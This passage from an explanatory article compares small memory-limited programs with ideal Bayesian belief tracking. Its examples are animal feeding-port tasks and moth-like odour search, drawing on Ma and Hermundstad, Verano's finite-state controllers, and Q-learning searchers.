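| 4 | 1,048,576 | 4,979 | 104 | 22 |
| 5 | 312,500,000 | 263,428 | 4,122 | 32 |

Ma and Hermundstad found the programs they call structurally Bayesian by dividing the range of beliefs into equal bins, one for each memory state. They applied Bayes' rule to each bin's belief and drew an arrow to the bin nearest the result. They repeated this for different ranges, and also allowed any arrow to lead to the second-nearest bin. Without these variations, they would have missed some useful programs, as the four-bin example shows.

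### One program that rounds beliefs and one that does not

With five equal bins over the whole range, this procedure gives a good program without any adjustment:

| Memory state | Probability that B is better | Choice | After a reward | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 0.15 | A | A2 | A1 |
| A1 | 0.33 | A | A2 | B1 |
| B1 | 0.50 | B | B3 | A1 |
| B2 | 0.67 | B | B3 | B1 |
| B3 | 0.85 | B | B3 | B2 |

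Once rewarded at B, the program leaves after three failures in a row. Once rewarded at A, it leaves after two. When it first arrives at either port, it goes back after one failure, as the ideal strategy does. The memory states are ordered from confidence in A to confidence in B, and every arrow either moves the program in the direction the evidence supports or keeps it at the end of the row. The program passes the rounding test and earns about 0.3045.

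A program with four memory states can do well without any such order:

| Memory state | Choice | After a reward | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | A1 | B1 |
| B1 | B | B2 | A1 |
| B2 | B | B3 | B3 |
| B3 | B | B1 | B1 |

At port A, this program follows ordinary win-stay, lose-switch. After a reward in B1, it chooses B two more times, whatever the results, and then returns to B1, where the next result determines whether it repeats the cycle or leaves B. It earns 0.287, more than win-stay, lose-switch.

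No division of beliefs into intervals can produce these moves. Suppose B2 represented some belief that the agent could reach. A reward would raise the probability that B is better, and a failure would lower it. Both results lead to B3, so both updated beliefs would have to lie in B3's interval. But the original belief lies between them, so it would also belong to B3's interval rather than B2's.

The program works because failures are weak evidence in this task. Even the better port fails 60 per cent of the time, so ignoring two results after a reward loses little information. The ideal strategy would also stay through two failures at that point. Many arrangements of arrows delay switching after a reward, and a short delay is enough to beat win-stay, lose-switch.

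### The best program of each size

Counting the good programs does not show which is best, because 4,172 non-Bayesian programs could all rank below a few Bayesian ones. The published figures do show which is best for some sizes.

The five-state Bayesian program belongs to a family in which each port has a row of memory states. A reward moves the program to the top of the current port's row, and a failure moves it down one step. A failure at the bottom moves it to the bottom of the other port's row.

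| Memory states | Division between the ports | Reward per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.278 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.288 |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 0.299 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 0.3045 |
| 6 | 3 and 3 | 0.311 |
| Unlimited (ideal strategy) | – | 0.316 |

The program in the table is the best one with three memory states. Ma and Hermundstad found only two other good programs of that size, both variants of this one. In one variant, the top memory state at the two-state port leads back to the bottom one whatever the result, and the program earns 0.284. The other variant starts at the top of that port's row when it arrives and earns 0.279.

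With five memory states, the program in the table is the best or almost the best. Ma and Hermundstad report 0.304 for their top five-state program. Even if they truncated that figure instead of rounding it, the true value is below 0.305, so no program in their collection can beat the one in the table by more than about 0.0005, though a non-Bayesian program might still beat it by less.

The researchers do not report the reward earned by the best program with four memory states. *New research shows why you don't need to be perfect* (2024), a news article from their institute, Janelia, supports the view that the leading programs resemble the ideal strategy. According to the article, the researchers first examined a handful of the best programs and were "a little disappointed", in Ma's words, to find that these did essentially what the ideal strategy does. They found the unfamiliar programs only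 when they looked further down the ranking. The article doesn't list the programs or their sizes, so the best four-state program remains uncertain.

### How the choice of bins affects the count

The figure of 1.4 per cent depends on the decision to use equal bins. Four equal bins centred on even odds always assign two memory states to each port. They therefore exclude a program from the same family that has one memory state for A and three for B. This program earns 0.294, and unequal intervals produce it exactly:

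| Memory state | Interval for the probability that B is better | Stored belief |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | below 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B1 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B2 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.65 |
| B3 | above 0.75 | 0.80 |

A failure in B3 gives 0.70, which belongs to B2. A failure in B2 gives 0.55, which belongs to B1, and a failure in B1 gives 0.41, which belongs to A1. The arrows for rewards and for a failure at A also agree with the intervals. The program therefore passes the rounding test, but the equal-bin procedure cannot generate it.

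The procedure also admits some programs that it should exclude. The three-state program that earns 0.284 returns from its top memory state at one port to the bottom one after either result. It fails the rounding test for the same reason as the program that commits to two more choices. Yet Ma and Hermundstad class all three good programs of this size, including this one, as Bayesian. Their collection can include it because an arrow may lead to the second-nearest bin, even when the program is already in the nearest one.

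Nobody has counted how many of the 4,230 programs would pass with free intervals and strict use of the nearest region. The number could be well above 58, because the procedure excludes every four-state program that divides its memory unequally between the ports, and every five-state program that gives one state to one port and four to the other.

### How the task affects the count

Ma and Hermundstad chose parameters that leave a large gap in performance between win-stay, lose-switch and the ideal strategy, because the good programs must fall within that gap. If the ports change places more often, old results become less useful and the gap narrows.

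With the same reward probabilities, the gap closes completely once the ports change places with probability 0.36 or more. Even a long run of rewards then cannot raise the belief that a port is the better one above 0.60, so a single failure always leaves the other port at least as likely to be better. The ideal strategy is therefore win-stay, lose-switch, and the top-ranked rule would be Bayesian.

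The results also depend on the threshold for a good program, which must earn more than 0.278. The best five-state program earns about 0.304. The program that commits to two more choices easily exceeds the threshold but closes only a quarter of the gap to the ideal strategy. Ma and Hermundstad don't report the share of Bayesian programs above a higher threshold, such as 0.30, which would be more informative about the best programs.

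### Different arrows, similar behaviour

Ma and Hermundstad define a mutation as moving one arrow or assigning one memory state to the other port. Nearly all the good programs belong to a single tree in which neighbouring programs differ by one mutation. To connect the rest, they added 262 programs that do not beat win-stay, lose-switch, bringing the total to 4,492.

A mutation may barely change an animal's observable behaviour, for instance because it alters an arrow that the program rarely uses. Ma and Hermundstad therefore compared the programs' behaviour as well as their structure. For every program, they computed how often each possible sequence of ten results and responses occurs. At each step, the animal either gets a reward or doesn't, then either stays at the port or leaves, so there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, sequences.

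From these frequencies they calculated how easily an observer could tell which program had produced a sequence. They called a program behaviourally Bayesian if it was no easier to tell apart from the structurally Bayesian programs than those programs were from one another, leaving aside two outliers. They divided the 4,492 programs as follows:

| Behaviour | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Structurally Bayesian | 65 | 1.4% |
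| Structurally different, but behaves like a Bayesian program | 1,452 | 32.3% |
| Non-Bayesian, but hard to tell from other programs | 2,387 | 53.1% |
| Non-Bayesian and easy to tell from other programs | 561 | 12.5% |
| Worse than random choice | 27 | 0.6% |

About a third of the programs therefore behave like rounded beliefs, while 1.4 per cent have the required structure. By contrast, 12.5 per cent are non-Bayesian and recognisable from their behaviour. This is a percentage of all programs in the tree, including those added to connect it, so it is not exactly a share of the good programs.

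Ma and Hermundstad sorted the 561 recognisable programs into nine groups with characteristic patterns of response. One mutation introduces a repeating pattern in which the program leaves a port after a failure and then leaves the next port after a reward. The ideal strategy never leaves a port after a reward, because the reward makes an already favoured port more likely to be the better one.

Such changes are rare. When Ma and Hermundstad built a second tree that linked programs with similar behaviour, 4,464 of the linked pairs were as similar as the measure allowed and only 28 were less similar. Most of the structurally different programs are therefore variations on a much smaller number of behaviours.

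Near-duplicates also affect the figure of 12.5 per cent. A program is easy to recognise only if few others produce the same sequences, so an unusual program and its many close copies may all fall into the group that is hard to recognise. The 12.5 per cent is therefore not an upper limit on non-Bayesian behaviour. By Ma and Hermundstad's measure, about two thirds of the programs behave in a non-Bayesian way, whether or not an observer could identify them individually.

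### Controllers that the collection leaves out

The collection does not contain every program with up to five memory states. One missing program has two memory states for each port, and each upper state leads back to the lower one whatever the result. It earns 0.291, but it alternates between two groups of memory states, (A1, B2) and (A2, B1). Ma and Hermundstad exclude periodic programs, so they leave this one out even though its long-run reward is well defined.

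They also considered only deterministic programs, but random moves between memory states help here, as they did with the two coins. In the original four-state program, when the agent is in the upper memory state for its port, that port is the better one with probability 0.85. A failure lowers this probability to 0.79. With the rest of the program unchanged, staying in the upper state would be better than moving down whenever the probability exceeds 0.61. The program moves down anyway, so it fails the conditional test.

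Always staying would be worse, because the agent would never leave the port. If it moves down after a random 40 per cent of such failures, its reward rises from 0.299 to 0.305. With this one change, the program with four memory states earns at least as much as any deterministic program with five.

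## Finding the source of a smell with a few memory states

The exact belief is a single number in the feeding-port task, but for a moth looking for a distant mate by smell, it includes a probability for every place where the source might be. Turbulence breaks the odour into thin filaments, so the moth smells it in short bursts separated by gaps of milliseconds to minutes. Moths typically fly upwind after a burst (surging) and sweep from side to side across the wind when they lose the odour (casting).

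Verano, Panizon and Celani searched for small controllers for this problem in *Olfactory search with finite-state controllers* (2023). Verano's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers* (2025), describes the same controllers in detail.

### A map that changes at every step

*Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (Loisy and Heinonen, 2023) defines the hidden state as the searcher's position relative to the source, and the exact belief as a distribution over these positions. Let $f(y\mid s)$ be the probability of observation $y$ at relative position $s$. Bayes' rule reweights the belief by $f(y\mid s)$ after each observation, and each move shifts the belief by one square. A step without a detection also changes the belief, because it makes positions where detections are common less likely.

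Verano's searcher moves on a grid of about 10,000 squares. At each step it either detects the odour or does not, then moves one square upwind, downwind, left or right. It knows the wind direction but not its own position or the source's. It starts at the downwind edge, and walls keep it on the grid. The aim is to reach the source as quickly as possible.

The detection probabilities come from recordings of a smoke plume that other researchers had used to study walking flies. For each square, Verano measured the fraction of time that the smoke concentration was above a threshold. The concentration at the source is about three times the threshold in the "weak" version of the problem and about nine times in the "strong" version. The optimisation treats detections at successive steps as independent, although in real smoke they come in clusters. Verano then tested the controllers on the original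 recordings, which include the clusters.

### The search for controllers

After observation $y$ in memory state $m$, the controller randomly chooses an action $a$ and a next memory state $m'$ together. Verano tried controllers with one to five memory states. A controller with four has 120 adjustable parameters, and one with five has 190.

Verano improved the controllers by gradient ascent, which makes many small changes that each raise the expected reward. Each round computes $\eta(s,m)$, the discounted time the searcher spends at position $s$ in memory state $m$, and $Q(s,m,a,m')$, the value of each choice at each position. The method then shifts probability towards the choices with the highest scores, where the score of a choice is

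$$\sum_s \eta(s,m)\,f(y\mid s)\,Q(s,m,a,m').$$

The product $\eta(s,m)f(y\mid s)$ is proportional to the probability of position $s$ given memory state $m$ and observation $y$. The optimiser therefore uses this distribution, the one from the conditional test, in every round, although the searcher never has access to it.

The published controllers are local optima. Verano ran the ascent from several random starting points and kept the best result for each size, but there is no proof that better controllers don't exist. When Verano added a fifth action, staying in place, the best controllers earned less than before. Adding an action cannot lower the true optimum, because the searcher can choose never to use it, so the ascent must have stopped at worse controllers than it found with four actions. Verano instead takes the drop as a sign that moving is better than waiting.

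The controllers are also optimal only for the simplified plume. Verano repeated the optimisation for a plume of dye in water. With three memory states, a controller optimised for smoke found the source in the real dye plume about as often as one optimised for dye, and could be faster.

### What each memory state does

With one memory state, the searcher takes a step upwind after a detection. Otherwise it wanders at random, mostly along the wind, and drifts slightly downwind.

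The larger controllers begin with a memory state that we can call "surge". Every detection in the smoke plume sends the controller to this state and the searcher one step upwind. If no further detection follows, the searcher keeps moving upwind for a random time, and then the behaviour depends on the number of memory states:

| Memory states | What follows an unsuccessful surge |
|---|---|
| 2 | A random walk with many sideways moves and a downwind drift |
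| 3 | Casting to the right, then to the left, and so on, with a slow downwind drift |
| 4 | A random local search, then casting to both sides as above |
| 5 | As with four, but after a longer surge that uses two memory states |

The controller moves between these memory states at random. If it leaves "surge" with probability $p$ after each step without a detection, the surge lasts $1/p$ steps on average. A random move replaces a counter, as in Hellman and Cover's coin problems, but the length of the surges varies widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the mean. The second surge state in the largest controller lowers the standard deviation to about 70 per cent of the mean for the same average length.

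Every detection resets the controller, so it keeps no record of how many detections came before or how far apart they were. The exact belief depends on both. Ten detections in quick succession suggest that the searcher is near the middle of the plume and close to the source, while a single detection could easily happen at the edge.

The ascent also found a different controller with three memory states, which performs about 30 per cent worse than the best one. After a surge, this controller searches upwind and downwind, and if that fails, it zigzags downwind. The controller with four memory states combines parts of both.

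### Search times

Verano compared the controllers with two other methods. Cast-and-surge is a hand-made rule that moves upwind after a detection, then casts in ever wider sweeps until the next detection. Infotaxis keeps the full map of probabilities, has access to the searcher's position, and chooses the move with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about the source. The table gives results for 1,000 searches in the recorded smoke plume. A search counts as successful if it finds the source in fewer than 10,000 steps, and the averages cover only successful searches.

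| Method | Weak odour: success | Weak odour: steps | Strong odour: success | Strong odour: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 memory state | 72.3% | 2,190 | 82.2% | 1,982 |
| 2 memory states | 99.5% | 1,075 | 99.6% | 1,052 |
| 3 memory states | 100% | 495 | 100% | 390 |
| 4 memory states | 100% | 440 | 100% | 336 |
| Cast-and-surge | 100% | 350 | 100% | 273 |
| Infotaxis | 100% | 209 | 99.9% | 197 |

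A searcher that knew where the source was would need 93.5 steps on average. With four memory states and a weak odour, the search takes more than twice as long as with infotaxis. Infotaxis is a rule of thumb, so the best search with unlimited memory may be faster still. Cast-and-surge is a little faster than the four-state controller, but it needs about a hundred memory states to time its sweeps. It also succeeds much less often when detections are independent, as they are in the simplified plume.

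The success rates depend a lot on the walls, which send lost searchers back towards the plume. When Verano moved the walls far away, success with a weak odour fell from 99.5 to 72.5 per cent for two memory states and from 100 to 88.7 per cent for four.

### Position or phase

A memory state that records the time since the last detection also contains information about the source, because a long gap is evidence that the searcher has left the plume. Suppose a searcher detects the odour at one step in five inside the plume and never outside it, and is 90 per cent sure that it is inside. If it stays where it is, ten steps without a detection lower that confidence to 49 per cent, and twenty lower it to 9 per cent.

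A memory state can also record a phase of a movement pattern, such as whether the searcher is sweeping left or right. This phase need not carry any information about where the source is. A searcher in the middle of the plume has no reason to prefer one side, but it has to pick one and keep going. Verano found that the ascent produced lopsided controllers even from symmetric starting points, because tiny numerical errors decided which side came first.

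Verano interprets the memory states as coarse beliefs about where the searcher is. "Surge" corresponds to being inside the plume, local search to being at its edge or upwind of the source, and both casting states to being outside it. On this reading, the two casting states represent the same belief, so they must differ in phase. The same is true of the two surge states in the largest controller, which together control how long a surge lasts.

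Verano's maps are also evidence against reading "cast left" as a belief that the plume is on the left. They show that this memory state is more common to the left of the plume than to the right, which Verano attributes to the walls. Being in "cast left" therefore raises the probability that the plume is on the right, yet the searcher moves left.

The published controllers support both readings. Their division into surging, local search and casting reflects where the searcher probably is, while the direction of a cast reflects a phase. Verano calls these functions a map and a clock, and says that small controllers seem to merge them.

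In *Optimal trajectories for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, Vergassola and colleagues (2024) computed nearly optimal searches based on the exact belief. In a strong wind, these searches also zigzag when there is no detection, so casting by itself does not show that a searcher lacks a belief.

### The three tests

The controllers fail the function test because they change memory states at random, so two searchers with the same exact belief can cast in opposite directions. They pass the conditional test, as every stochastic controller does at a local optimum.

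For the same reason, the transitions between memory states follow a rounding rule like the one in Wilson's controllers. Each memory state is the best one to continue from for some convex region of beliefs. Updating the distribution of positions given the current memory state for the latest observation and move gives a belief in the next memory state's region, or on a boundary if the controller chooses between two. This would hold for a controller optimised in this way on any task. The rule applies to the average over all searchers in a memory state, and the exact belief of any one of them may lie in another region.

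One would have to look at the distributions themselves to learn what the memory states mean. Verano does not report them, even though they follow directly from the $\eta(s,m)$ that the optimiser computes. The maps in the thesis show the reverse, the probability of each memory state given the searcher's position. For some controllers, Verano also reports the probability of each memory state given the time since the last detection.

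The probability of a memory state given a searcher's location can be quite different from the probability of a location given the memory state. Suppose searchers are in "surge" 90 per cent of the time when inside the plume and 20 per cent of the time when outside it. If they spend a quarter of their time inside, only 60 per cent of those in "surge" are in the plume, although a map of memory states would make "surge" look like a more reliable sign of being there.

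### How long to ignore a gap

Verano's ascent sets the average length of a surge along with everything else. In *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, Rando, James and colleagues (2025) directly varied how long a searcher ignores a gap. Their searcher computes the average strength of the odour when present, and the fraction of time it was present, over the last $T$ steps. It sorts the strength into five levels and the fraction into three, which gives 15 combinations. A sixteenth category, the void, means that the searcher detected nothing in those $T$ steps.

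The searcher used Q-learning to learn an action for each of the 15 combinations, over 100,000 practice searches in a detailed simulation of a turbulent plume. In the void, it followed a fixed rule, retracing its last $T$ steps and then moving at random. Rando and colleagues tested it from about 43,000 starting points inside the plume. Speed in the table is the length of the shortest path divided by the time taken, and failed searches count as zero.

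| Window (steps) | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.38 |

With a window of one step, the searcher treats every short gap as a sign that it has left the plume, and keeps turning back unnecessarily. With a window of 50 steps, it rarely makes this mistake, but takes 50 steps to react when it does leave the plume. The best window is 20 steps, though its advantage over 50 is mainly speed, since the success rate is almost the same.

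Rando and colleagues attribute the best window to the length of the gaps inside the plume, which last 10 steps on average. The match is loose, because the best window is twice the average gap and gap lengths have a standard deviation of 41 steps. The best window also depends on what the searcher does next. When the searcher moved at random in the void without first retracing its steps, the best window was only three to five steps, because a searcher that has drifted far away is unlikely to find the plume again by chance.

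A searcher can also set its own window. When Rando and colleagues set the window to the last gap the searcher had experienced, performance was close to that of the best fixed window.

This searcher needs far more memory than Verano's. Its current category, one of 16, is not enough to work out the next one, which also depends on the reading about to drop out of the window. Storing only whether it detected the odour at each of the last 20 steps would take about a million memory states, and the searcher also stores the strength of each reading and a record of past averages.

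### A learned clock

In a further experiment, Rando and colleagues replaced the fixed rule for the void with 50 memory states that count the steps since the searcher entered it. The searcher learned an action for each state. In 20 training runs, it learned to continue upwind for about six steps, cast to one side and then cast to the other, with hardly any steps downwind. The learned strategy did better than all four hand-made rules they tried. At any moment, 26 per cent of searchers were in the void, compared with at least 40 per cent under the two hand-made rules they analysed in detail. In the most intermittent of five unfamiliar plumes, 91 per cent of searches still succeeded.

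This controller's learned moves are deterministic, so a searcher that has counted to 20 has always made the same 20 moves. The count therefore gives both the time since the searcher entered the void and its position relative to the entry point, which is usually near the edge of the plume. In Verano's controllers, a searcher in "cast right" may have been casting for one step or for thirty, so its memory state gives much less information about its position.

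Rando and colleagues also map how often searchers at each position are in the void, but do not report the distribution of positions for each count. They write that the quantitative relationship between such memories and beliefs "remains to be understood".

A clock can work well even without the 15 odour categories. Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, trained a searcher whose only record of the odour is the time since the last detection. It isn't given the average wind direction, so it estimates it from a running average of the wind it senses. In a simulated plume where the wind's fluctuations were as large as its average speed, about 90 per cent of searches succeeded, compared with 50 to 70 per cent for a version of cast-and-surge tuned to the same plume.

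With the same clock, the searcher moved very differently depending on how far back the wind average reached. With a short average, it followed an irregular path with no deliberate casting. With a long one, it made wide sweeps and loops that slowly spiralled towards the source. Both versions succeeded about equally often. Piro and colleagues did not test a searcher that tracks the exact belief in this plume, so it is not known how much faster exact tracking would have made the search.
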